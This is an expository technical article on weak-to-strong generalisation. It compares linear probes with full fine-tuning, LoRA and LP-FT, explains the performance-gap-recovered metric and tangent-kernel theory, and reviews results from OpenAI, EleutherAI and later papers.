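# Weak-to-strong generalisation with linear probes and with full fine-tuning

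## The weak-to-strong experiment and the two ways to train the student

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a capable model learns from the answers of a less capable one and becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Researchers study it as a small-scale version of an AI safety problem, which is how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer judge reliably. There are two main ways to train the capable model. Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Linear probing leaves the weights unchanged and fits a linear classifier to the model's internal activations. Fine-tuning gave higher accuracy in the first experiments, but a probe gives clearer evidence of what the model had already learned before it was given the weaker model's answers.

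Developers steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person could not confidently say whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

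An experiment on supervising superhuman systems can't be scored if nobody can check the systems' work. Burns and colleagues therefore studied a scaled-down version of the problem, in which a small language model stood in for the human supervisor and a much larger one for the superhuman system. They used tasks with known correct answers.

### Three training runs

The models all came from the GPT-4 family and had only been through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. There were three kinds of task. The first used 22 public language datasets, each converted into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model must find the best first move. The third used the human preference data that trained ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of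 two responses a person would prefer.

For each task, the team did three training runs. They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels to make a weak supervisor, which could do the task but made many errors. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and the team trained a large model, the strong student, on only these weak labels. Finally, they trained the large model on correct labels instead. Its score in this last run is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with good supervision.

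On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other, keeping examples that shared a question or a premise in the same half. If the supervisor had labelled its own training examples, it could have repeated correct answers from memory, and some of the truth would have leaked to the student. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test. The weak labels on the language tasks are soft, meaning that the student sees the supervisor's probabilities (say, 0.7 for "yes"), while the chess labels are hard, so the student sees only the move that the supervisor ranks highest.

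The ceiling run is used only for measurement, because nobody would have the correct labels in the situation the experiment imitates. Burns and colleagues also acknowledge that they checked their students against correct answers many times while developing their methods, so they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets.

Three scores come out of this, and the usual summary of them is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

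PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If a supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, its student gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has covered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

PGR is easy to misread. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 61% and a ceiling at 62%, PGR is again 0.5, although the student has gained only one point, and a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy would move it to 0 or 1. The ceiling also depends on the training procedure. When the student is a probe, the ceiling is also a probe, trained on correct labels, and in their probing runs Burns and colleagues used probes on small models as supervisors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a probe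 reaches 67%, with its supervisor at 60% and its ceiling at 70%. Its PGR is 0.7, higher than the 0.5 of the fine-tuned student above, yet it answers fewer questions correctly. Any comparison of the two procedures therefore needs the accuracies as well as the PGR.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used the same design in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with two small open Qwen models and separate training data for teacher and student. On a task of judging chat responses, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents reached 0.97 on the same task in five days. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on a production-scale Claude model, the gain was within the noise. A high PGR may therefore depend heavily on the particular dataset and pair of models.

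### Probes, full fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at a given layer, treated as a vector, is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Finally, a set of weights called the unembedding layer converts the last representation into probabilities for the next word.

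A linear probe replaces only that last step. Write h(x) for the representation of an input x. For a yes-or-no task the probe computes

p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

where w is a vector with one entry for each entry of h(x), b is a single number, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b and nothing else. In geometric terms, every input is a point in a space with as many dimensions as h(x) has entries, and the probe places one flat boundary through that space, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. If the representation has 4,000 entries, the probe has 4,001 numbers to learn, while the model underneath may have billions, all of which stay frozen. Burns and colleagues attached their probes to the final representation, just before the unembedding layer.

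For full fine-tuning on the language tasks, they replaced the unembedding layer with a small linear classifier with two outputs, starting from the unembedding weights for the characters "0" and "1". They then trained this classifier together with all the layers below it. A fine-tuned student therefore ends in a linear readout, as a probe does, but fine-tuning can change the representation h(x) as well as the decision boundary. This change in the representation is usually called feature learning, and it cannot happen with a probe because h(x) stays fixed.

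Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer weights. It keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W + BA and training adjusts only B and A. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million weights. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold 64,000. LoRA limits how the layer can change, but the representation still changes, so it belongs on the fine-tuning side of the comparison. Burns and colleagues tried LoRA hoping that a restricted update would keep the student from imitating the weak labels, but they found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning at any rank they tried.

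### The elicitation hypothesis

It is not obvious that a student should beat its supervisor, because training rewards it for matching the weak labels, including the errors. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

They expect better because of pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, they argue, should also have some internal representation of whether a piece of code does what the user wanted. If so, the supervisor doesn't need to teach the task. Its labels only have to pick out the intended concept from the many that the strong model already represents. This is the elicitation hypothesis. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, likewise describes the aim as drawing out latent knowledge. A forum post, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*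 (2025), compares this to a student who reads a textbook full of typos but considers only grammatical sentences. The student can't learn the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

If the hypothesis is right, the effect should be absent in a model with little pretraining and appear as pretraining continues. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on saved intermediate versions of two open models, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were models of about one billion parameters, and the tasks were to judge which response is more helpful or more harmless. The earliest versions, such as the first 15 of Pythia, essentially failed to beat the supervisor. Later versions did beat it, and their accuracy improved for a while before levelling off. Pretraining is the natural explanation,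 since the architecture didn't change within each series.

Yao and colleagues also report that the accuracy of a linear probe on each version closely tracks the performance of the weakly supervised student, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. That figure deserves some caution because the students are effectively linear probes too. They are described as fine-tuned, but their reported accuracies come from a linear head on a frozen model, and one would expect the accuracies of two linear readouts of the same representation to be correlated.

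"The model already knows" can mean two different things. The representation may contain the answer in a form that a linear classifier can read directly. Or the model may have the components of the answer, which training still has to combine or make more prominent. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a case of the second kind. Their student, a two-layer network, starts with the small region of its input space that contains the relevant direction, but not the direction itself. It learns the direction by training on the weak model's outputs. They also call this elicitation, although the training changes the student's features.

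A probe cannot build a new representation, so if a probe trained on weak labels beats the supervisor, the information it used was already present in the strong model in linear form. The early Pythia versions serve as a control, because they show that fitting a linear classifier to a large vector of activations is not enough by itself. Success with full fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the student may have used knowledge that was present but not linearly readable, or it may have learned something new from the labels.

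A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The knowledge may be there in a form that no linear boundary can separate, or it may be readable at an earlier layer than the one probed.

### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues stress two ways in which their experiment is probably easier than the problem it stands for. The first is that a small model's errors are probably harder for the student to imitate than human errors would be. Pretraining does not particularly reward a large language model for learning how a small one goes wrong, but it does reward learning how people think and write, because people wrote most of the training text. A future model may therefore have a very clear representation of what a human judge would say, and training on human labels may elicit that. Freezing the weights does not prevent this, because if both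 the truth and the human verdict are linearly readable, a probe trained on human verdicts will fit the verdicts better than the truth.

Burns and colleagues tested how much this could matter by adding to every question a sentence that revealed the supervisor's answer, which made imitation trivially easy. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The test is extreme, but it shows that the student's advantage depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to predict. The 2025 forum post raises the related worry that imitation also becomes easier if the strong model's pretraining data includes text produced by the weak model or similar models.

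The second difference is that the pretraining data already contains human-level answers. One of the language datasets consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think it very likely that the pretraining text included similar questions in some form. It also included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher. The strong model had therefore been trained on examples of competent performance before it received any weak labels, and those labels may only have elicited what it had already learned. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in the data like this. A model might acquire it only as a by-product of other learning, and it might be harder to elicit. The forum post concludes, pessimistically, that the method's ceiling should lie near the best performance in the pretraining data, which in many fields is that of top human experts, though it accepts that a model's architecture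 might allow it to do somewhat better.

Burns and colleagues avoid the second difficulty in one experiment. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs, and trained linear probes on those labels using two DINO models, which learn from images without any labels. The probes beat AlexNet and recovered roughly half of the gap to their ceilings, so weak-to-strong generalisation does not require pretraining on examples of the right answer. However, the categories were ordinary ones, such as kinds of animal and household object, and a model that learns to tell images apart would probably learn to separate them.

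## What each procedure can and cannot change

### The two gradients

A probe and a fully fine-tuned student both end in a linear readout, which gives an input x the score

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

and turns it into a probability p = σ(s). (The classifier that Burns and colleagues fine-tuned has two outputs, but on a yes-or-no question only the difference between them matters, so it reduces to this formula.)

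Let y be the weak label, a number from 0 to 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals y. Gradient descent finds the derivative of L with respect to each adjustable number and moves that number a small step in the opposite direction. The derivative of L with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives

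∂L/∂s = p − y

which is the student's prediction minus the weak label. For the probe, the chain rule then gives

∂L/∂w = (p − y) h(x) and ∂L/∂b = p − y

Full fine-tuning makes the same two updates and adds one for every earlier weight θ:

∂L/∂θ = (p − y) ∂s/∂θ = (p − y) w · ∂h(x)/∂θ

The weak label enters all of these only through p − y. Suppose the right answer is "yes", the student predicts 0.9 and the supervisor's label is 0.2. The difference is 0.7, so both procedures lower the score, which in this case makes the student worse. The probe does it by moving w away from h(x) and reducing b. For a step of size η, the score of any other input x′ changes by

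−η (p − y) (h(x) · h(x′) + 1)

so the probe also lowers the score of other inputs with similar representations. If many of those inputs have correct labels, their updates push the other way and the mistake may have little effect. Fine-tuning can also move h(x) itself, and so separate this input from its neighbours. This lets it learn distinctions that the original representation doesn't make linearly, but it also gives it a way to fit individual mistakes. If two inputs have exactly the same representation, a probe must always give them the same answer, however long it trains.

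The gradient for the earlier weights also has w as a factor. If w started at zero, that gradient would be zero, and the first step of full fine-tuning would be the same as a probe's. If w starts at random values, the first updates push the representation in directions that have little to do with the task. Burns and colleagues avoided both problems on the language tasks by starting w from the unembedding weights.

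### Convexity, layers and side effects

With h(x) fixed, the score is linear in w and b, and the cross-entropy is convex in the score. The probe's loss is therefore convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. With a penalty on the size of w, the loss has exactly one minimum, and training reaches it from any starting point.

Without the penalty, the solution may not be unique. If the representation has more entries than there are training examples, many choices of w will usually fit the labels equally well. If the labels are hard and a flat boundary separates them perfectly, training can always reduce the loss further by making w longer, so w never converges. Burns and colleagues trained their language-task probes without a penalty for up to 200 passes through the data and used agreement with held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. Their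 results may therefore depend somewhat on when training stopped, even though the problem is convex.

Full fine-tuning does not guarantee a unique solution. The score is a non-linear function of the earlier weights, so the loss can have many minima, and two students that match the weak labels equally well may disagree on new inputs. The outcome depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the stopping time. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned for only two passes on the language tasks, yet accuracy on the correct answers often rose and then fell as the student began to learn the supervisor's errors. They could locate the peak because they had the correct answers. A supervisor without those answers would have to rely on agreement with held-out weak labels, which may peak at a different time.

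Training a probe requires choosing which layer to read. Each layer supplies a different h(x), and so a different convex problem with its own solution. Burns and colleagues read only the last layer, and it is unclear how to choose between layers without correct labels. The obvious criterion, agreement with held-out weak labels, could favour a layer from which the supervisor's errors are easy to predict.

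Training a linear probe leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the model produces exactly the same text as before once the probe is removed and the original unembedding layer is restored. Several probes for different questions can share one model, and its representations can be computed once and reused on every pass. Full fine-tuning changes layers that the model also uses for other tasks, so its behaviour on those tasks may change, and restoring the old unembedding layer would not restore the original model.

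RoBERTa-base, a language model that Facebook researchers released in 2019, illustrates the numbers involved. It is tiny by current standards, but much of the evidence later in this section comes from it. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 125 million parameters and uses LoRA at rank 8 on 768 × 768 matrices. Each matrix then has 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 trainable numbers. The other counts in the table follow from the model's standard 12-layer architecture.

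| Procedure | What trains | Trainable numbers in RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | w and b | 769 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Additions to two attention matrices in each layer, plus the readout | About 296,000 |
| Last layer only | All weights of the last layer, plus the readout | About 7.1 million |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | About 125 million |

Full fine-tuning adjusts about 160,000 times as many numbers as the probe, but the count alone is a poor guide to what a student can fit. With a few hundred training examples, the probe's 769 numbers are usually enough to reproduce any set of labels, including wrong ones. The fit also depends on which input features those numbers multiply.

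### Fine-tuning as a longer linear model

If training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values θ₀, a first-order approximation describes the new score:

s(x; θ) ≈ s(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ) ∂s(x; θ₀)/∂θⱼ

The sum runs over all the weights. For a given input, the derivatives at θ₀ are fixed, and training changes only their coefficients. This is a linear model that uses the derivatives, called tangent features, the way a probe uses h(x).

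The derivative of the score with respect to w is h(x), and the derivative with respect to b is 1. The probe's features are therefore one block of the tangent feature vector. In RoBERTa-base, they make up 769 of about 125 million entries, and the rest are derivatives with respect to the earlier weights. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two inputs' tangent features, and it measures how far a training step on one input moves the score of the other.

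In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) use this view to cover both procedures with one theory. Their student is a linear classifier on a long feature vector, which can represent a model's activations (for probing) or its tangent features (for fine-tuning). They prove that, in an idealised setting with normally distributed features, this student can approach perfect accuracy when trained on labels from a supervisor barely better than chance. The theory applies to fine-tuning only if the weights stay close to their starting values.

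If the tangent features stay nearly fixed during fine-tuning, the two procedures differ much less. Fine-tuning, like training a probe, becomes a convex problem, and a penalty on the distance from the starting weights gives it a single solution. The procedures still use different features, and the fine-tuned solution still depends on the initial readout w, because w appears in the tangent features of every earlier weight.

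Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, make that dependence explicit by splitting the kernel into two parts. For a student with a single score, their formula becomes

K(x, x′) = [h(x) · h(x′) + 1] + Σ (w · ∂h(x)/∂θ) (w · ∂h(x′)/∂θ)

where the sum runs over the earlier weights. The first part is the one in the probe's update above. The second exists only in fine-tuning, and it grows with the square of the length of w. Doubling w makes this part four times as large, but it only doubles the gradient that reaches the representation. With a longer w, fine-tuning can therefore produce the same change in score with a smaller change in h(x).

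The representation still changes in this regime, although the literature often describes the regime as having "fixed features". Those features are the derivatives with respect to the weights. A small weight change shifts h(x) slightly, in a direction that these derivatives determine in advance.

### How well the approximation describes language models

The approximation fails when the weights move far enough for the derivatives themselves to change. Long training and high learning rates make this more likely, and so does a large initial error. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove a bound that shows how some of these factors combine. For a squared-error loss, with a penalty of strength λ that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values, the distance the weights have moved after training time t is at most

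2 · C · E · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

where C measures how sharply the outputs respond to the weights and E is the error before fine-tuning. Without the penalty the last factor becomes t, so the permitted distance grows for as long as training continues. With it, the distance can never exceed 2CE/λ. This is an upper limit, so a long run without a penalty may still stay close to its starting point.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the approximation on RoBERTa-base, mainly on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank prompt, such as a film review followed by a blank for "great" or "terrible", and compared ordinary fine-tuning with a classifier built on the pretrained model's kernel. The kernel classifier reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance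 on 12 of the 14 tasks. On film-review sentiment with 16 examples per class, the kernel classifier scored 88.3% and fine-tuning scored 89.0%.

A good score for the kernel doesn't prove that fine-tuning behaves linearly, since the kernel and fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy in different ways. The researchers therefore also checked whether the first-order formula, given the fine-tuned weights, recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and they measured how much the kernel changed during training. Eight tasks consistently passed all three tests. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and recovering half of the improvement is a lenient standard for predicting which individual labels a student will copy.

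The kernel scored far below fine-tuning on some tasks. On a task of sorting questions by type, fine-tuning with 16 examples per class scored 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%. The prompt for that task was just a colon, and Malladi and colleagues suggest that it gave the model too little information about the task. When they replaced the prompts with an ordinary classification head, the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel reached 16 points on tasks where it had been no more than 3 with prompts. That head started from a linear-probe solution, so a good initial readout was not enough to keep training close to linear. On a news-topic task the kernel did well, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser still left the linear regime, apparently because the best-performing learning rate was high.

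Their theory explains why prompts help. If the pretrained model already answers a prompted task almost perfectly, the error p − y is close to zero on every example and the weights barely need to move. They prove that, under this condition, fine-tuning becomes linear as the network's width goes to infinity.

Weak labels break the theorem's condition. Suppose a strong model already gives the right answer with near certainty and its supervisor mislabels 30% of the examples. With hard labels, p − y is then close to 1 or −1 on those examples. The condition is only sufficient, so fine-tuning on weak labels may still be close to linear, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this. The experiments don't settle the question, because they used correct labels, a small model and far fewer examples than the 50,000 puzzles on which Burns and colleagues trained their chess students.

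More recent evidence is also mixed. In their 2026 paper, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA on two tasks and compared its outputs with those of its linearised version. They report that a stronger penalty on weight movement brings the two closer, but on film-review sentiment a mild penalty moved them further apart. Compared with no penalty, λ = 0.5 cut the movement of the weights from 2.52 to 0.70 but raised the distance between the outputs from 2.79 to 3.33. The distance then fell to 2.30 at λ = 10 and 1.71 at λ = 50, while accuracy fell from 91.6% without the penalty to 91.2% and 89.3% respectively. On this task, keeping the weights closer to their starting point therefore made the linear description more accurate only when the penalty was strong enough.

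The regime also affects what the student learns. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies this in diagonal linear networks, a toy model in which the output is linear in the input but each coefficient is a product of weights. In the linear, or "lazy", regime, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which tends to rely on many features. In the rich regime, where the features change, training finds a sparse solution that uses only a few. Pretraining sets the starting weights and can shift fine-tuning from one regime to the other. Two fine-tuned students could therefore fit the same labels but generalise differently because their pretraining differed. It is uncertain how far this carries over to large language models.

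### Methods between a probe and full fine-tuning

One way to move gradually from a probe to full fine-tuning is to train the last few layers and freeze the rest. The representation at the highest frozen layer stays fixed, and the trainable layers act as a non-linear classifier on top of it. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that, in the linearised view, the kernel of the whole network is a sum of one kernel per layer, so freezing a layer removes its term. A probe keeps only the term for the readout. The student can still form new combinations of what the frozen layers compute, but it can't recover information that those layers discarded.

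LoRA trains only about 0.2% of the weights in the RoBERTa-base example, which puts it much closer to a probe than to full fine-tuning by parameter count, but it changes the representation as other fine-tuning does. Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent stays in the linear regime, then LoRA with a high enough rank has almost the same kernel and so learns almost the same function. They treat LoRA as a random projection of the gradients, which approximately preserves their inner products. Tomihari and Sato also argue that LoRA approximates full fine-tuning, in a simpler model whose representation is a linear function of the input. In the linear regime, LoRA is a version of full fine-tuning that trains fewer weights, and there is little reason to expect it to be much better at ignoring a supervisor's errors.

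Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, or LP-FT, trains a probe first and then uses it as the initial readout for fine-tuning the whole model. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) introduced this method to protect useful pretrained features from the large early updates that a poor readout causes. With ordinary labels, LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy on test data that resembled the training data and 68.9% on data that did not, both higher than probing or fine-tuning alone.

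The gradients may explain why the representation changes less in LP-FT. After probing, p − y is smaller on average, so the first updates to the earlier weights are smaller. Tomihari and Sato add that w grows more during probing than in ordinary fine-tuning, so the second stage can change the score with less change in h(x). They also note that people usually run the second stage at a lower learning rate.

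Burns and colleagues also tried LP-FT with weak labels in 2023, and like LoRA, it did not improve on plain fine-tuning. They say that both experiments were preliminary and that they did not tune each method optimally. They also report no scores, so the results are weak evidence that the methods cannot help.

LP-FT may nevertheless help less with weak labels, for two reasons. First, the plain fine-tuning runs on the language tasks already started from a meaningful readout, so LP-FT had less to fix. Second, at the minimum of an unpenalised probe's loss, the sum of (p − y) h(x) over the training examples is zero, so a linear readout cannot fit any more of the remaining error. Fine-tuning from that point must make its first improvements by changing the representation. When the labels are correct, the remaining error consists of correct answers that the probe missed, but when they are weak, it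 also includes the supervisor's mistakes that the probe did not copy, and the second stage trains the student to fit those as well.

Stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, brought no significant improvement either. Weight decay normally pulls weights towards zero, so this did not test a penalty that pulls them towards their pretrained values. Burns and colleagues suggest that, tuning aside, these methods may have failed because the strong students were already poor at imitating the weak labels, which left little imitation to prevent. Such methods could matter more when a student can easily reproduce its supervisor's errors.

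## How the two compare in measured accuracy

Full fine-tuning can change the representation as well as the classifier on top of it, so it should be at least as accurate as a linear probe when the labels are correct and plentiful. The outcome is harder to predict with weak labels, because changing the representation also helps the student fit its supervisor's mistakes. Fine-tuning is usually more accurate in published comparisons, but most of them changed something besides the training method.

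### GPT-4-family models on language tasks

In 2023, Burns and colleagues used both methods to train strong models on correct labels from a subset of their yes-or-no language datasets. Linear probes on the final layer averaged 72% accuracy, and fully fine-tuned models averaged 82%. The classes were balanced, so random guessing would score 50%.

They conclude that the final activations do not represent the best solution to most of these tasks in a completely linear form. That is a reasonable reading, but the ten-point gap doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge is non-linear. The gap may also arise because an earlier layer is easier to read, because fine-tuning taught the model something new, or because a probe with thousands of inputs had too few examples to find the best boundary.

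Both procedures did worse with weak labels. Burns and colleagues plot those averages without stating them, but another of their results gives an upper limit for fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a student on weak labels and then fitted a probe to it with correct labels, the probe reached 78%, noticeably more than the student itself. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore averaged less than 78%, so the weak labels lowered its accuracy by more than four points. For the weakly trained probe, they state only that it scored below 72%. It is unclear from these figures how much of fine-tuning's ten-point lead remains with weak labels.

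In another set of runs, Burns and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with probes on models of different sizes. They report that the trends matched those from fine-tuning, where PGR on the language tasks rose with the size of both supervisor and student. The probes were less accurate, but the runs were much faster.

These runs do not isolate the effect of freezing the student, because the supervisors were also probes. A probe on a small model is probably a worse supervisor than the same model after fine-tuning, so the probe students may have scored lower partly because they had worse labels. The training schedules differed too. Probes were trained for up to 200 passes in batches of 128 examples, and fine-tuned models for two passes in batches of 32, so a probe could receive up to 25 times as many updates on a dataset of the same size. The extra updates don't necessarily favour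 the probe, because a fine-tuned student given 200 passes would probably fit more of the supervisor's errors. A cleaner test would use the same weak labels for both students and tune each schedule separately.

The probe runs cover only part of the original experiment, in which fine-tuning results varied a lot between tasks. On the language datasets, the largest fine-tuned students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On the ChatGPT preference data, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. A yes-or-no probe could not do the chess task as Burns and colleagues set it up, because the student had to write out a move. It could do the preference task, where even the fine-tuned model ends in a linear head that gives each response a single score. A probe result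 on the preference task would be useful because fine-tuning did worst on it and it is the closest of the tasks to how developers train assistants.

### Probes on frozen image models

The experiment with AlexNet and the DINO image models avoids one of these problems, because the supervisor was an ordinary trained network, not a probe. Burns and colleagues trained the probes on 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and tested the supervisor and students on another 10,000 photographs.

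AlexNet scored 56.6%. A probe on the smaller DINO model, a ResNet-50, scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. A probe on the larger one, the vision transformer ViT-B/8, scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. The transformer probe gained more over AlexNet than the ResNet probe did (7.6 points against 4.1), but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was 11.2 points higher. The transformer probe trained on AlexNet's labels also scored slightly higher than the ResNet probe trained on correct labels, which suggests that the quality of the frozen representation can matter as much as the quality of the labels.

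The experiment shows that a probe can beat a supervisor whose weights were all trained for the task. However, Burns and colleagues did not fine-tune the DINO models, so both ceilings come from probes, and the 40,000 training images include only about 40 per category. A fine-tuned ceiling or a larger training set might give quite different PGRs.

### Llama 3 with a fine-tuned supervisor

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made a more closely matched comparison in 2024. The supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Llama 3 8B, had eight billion. The team used 25 language datasets, mostly from the OpenAI experiment, and set aside four on which supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly.

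The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUCs). An AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. Chance is 0.5, as it is for accuracy on balanced classes, but a classifier with a high AUC can still have low accuracy if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

The trained student beat its supervisor on all 21 remaining datasets. EleutherAI then fitted two simpler classifiers, a logistic probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier, to the same supervisor's predictions, using frozen activations from layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers. The probe had a penalty on large weights, and the nearest-neighbour classifier judged each input by the weak labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. Both did worse than the trained student on many datasets, sometimes with extremely low PGRs, and better on a few. Changing the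 layer, the penalty or the number of neighbours gave no clear improvement, although the middle layers seemed slightly better than the early and late ones.

The nearest-neighbour classifier can draw curved boundaries, yet it did not consistently outperform the logistic probe. This suggests that the probe's straight boundary was not its only problem. But the nearest-neighbour classifier has its own weaknesses, since distances between long activation vectors may depend mostly on features unrelated to the task.

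The student in this comparison was trained with rank-8 LoRA, so the experiment does not directly test full fine-tuning. Its loss also had a term that rewards confident predictions, but that term probably explains little of the difference. The student did better with the term than with the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a paired t-test gave p = 0.135, so the average benefit may be zero.

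EleutherAI also used the frozen classifiers to clean the training data. In one test, it dropped the 10% of examples on which a classifier disagreed most strongly with the weak label and trained the student on the rest. In another, it replaced the weak labels with the classifier's predictions. Neither worked as well as ordinary training on the weak labels. Strong disagreement may mean that the weak label is wrong, but it may also mean that the example is hard and the classifier got it wrong, in which case filtering removes a correct label.

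Probes look worse in EleutherAI's runs than in OpenAI's, and one likely reason is the difference in supervisors. OpenAI's probe students only had to outperform supervisors that were also probes, while EleutherAI's had to outperform a small model trained with LoRA. The runs also differed in layer, penalty and ceiling.

### One probe score and two ceilings

The average ceilings of 72% and 82% in the OpenAI experiment show how much the ceiling matters. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a supervisor scores 65%, a probe trained on its labels scores 70%, and a student fine-tuned on the same labels scores 74%.

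| Student | Accuracy | PGR with the probe ceiling (72%) | PGR with the fine-tuning ceiling (82%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, weak labels (invented) | 70% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned, weak labels (invented) | 74% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| Probe, correct labels | 72% | 1.00 | 0.41 |

When PGR is calculated with each student's own ceiling, the probe again scores higher than the fine-tuned model, 0.71 against 0.53, despite being less accurate. When the fine-tuning ceiling is used for both, the probe's PGR falls to 0.29. Even a probe trained on correct labels would reach only 0.41 on this scale, so a low value doesn't show that the probe copied its supervisor's errors.

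In this example, the probe loses less accuracy to weak labels than the fine-tuned student does, but it is still less accurate overall. The weakly trained probe scores 12 points below the fine-tuning ceiling. Ten of those points are the gap between the two ceilings, which remains even with correct labels, and the other two come from the weak labels. The fine-tuned student scores eight points below the same ceiling, all because of the weak labels.

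The probe ceiling also fails as a reference when the supervisor scores above it, which could easily happen if the supervisor is fine-tuned and the student is not. If the supervisor scored 73%, one point above the probe ceiling, the 70% probe would have a PGR of (70 − 73) / (72 − 73) = 3. That would look like a large success, even though the student did worse than its supervisor. Using the fine-tuning ceiling gives a more sensible −0.33.

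EleutherAI defines the ceiling as a copy of the large model trained on correct labels and mentions no separate ceiling for probes. Its probe PGRs therefore seem to include both the performance lost by freezing the model and the performance lost by training on weak labels. They can also become extreme when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. For example, if the AUC were 0.95 for the supervisor, 0.96 for the ceiling and 0.90 for the probe, the PGR would be −5. When the team compared layers and penalties, it plotted the probe's AUC minus the weak labels' AUC, which does not require dividing by that gap.

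The probe ceiling is the right one for studying how well a readout resists label errors, but choosing how to train a model requires the fine-tuning ceiling or just the accuracies.

### Whether methods found with probes carry over

Even if fine-tuning is more accurate, researchers could use probes to find methods that also improve fine-tuning, using little compute. Burns and colleagues used probes this way, and first saw positive results for two of their main methods, a confidence loss and bootstrapping, in probe experiments.

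The confidence loss mixes the weak label with the student's own current answer. With ŷ equal to 1 if the student's prediction p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, the loss on one example is

L = (1 − α) CE(p, y) + α CE(p, ŷ)

where CE is the cross-entropy and α sets how much weight the student's own answer gets. The gradient with respect to the student's score s is then

∂L/∂s = p − [(1 − α) y + α ŷ]

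In the earlier case, the right answer is "yes", the student predicts 0.9 and the weak label is 0.2, so the ordinary loss gives an error of 0.7. With α = 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the target rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the error falls to 0.1, so the student is pushed in the wrong direction only a seventh as hard. If the right answer had been "no", the higher target would have weakened a useful correction by the same amount. Moving the target towards the student's own answer therefore helps only if the student is right often enough when it disagrees with its supervisor.

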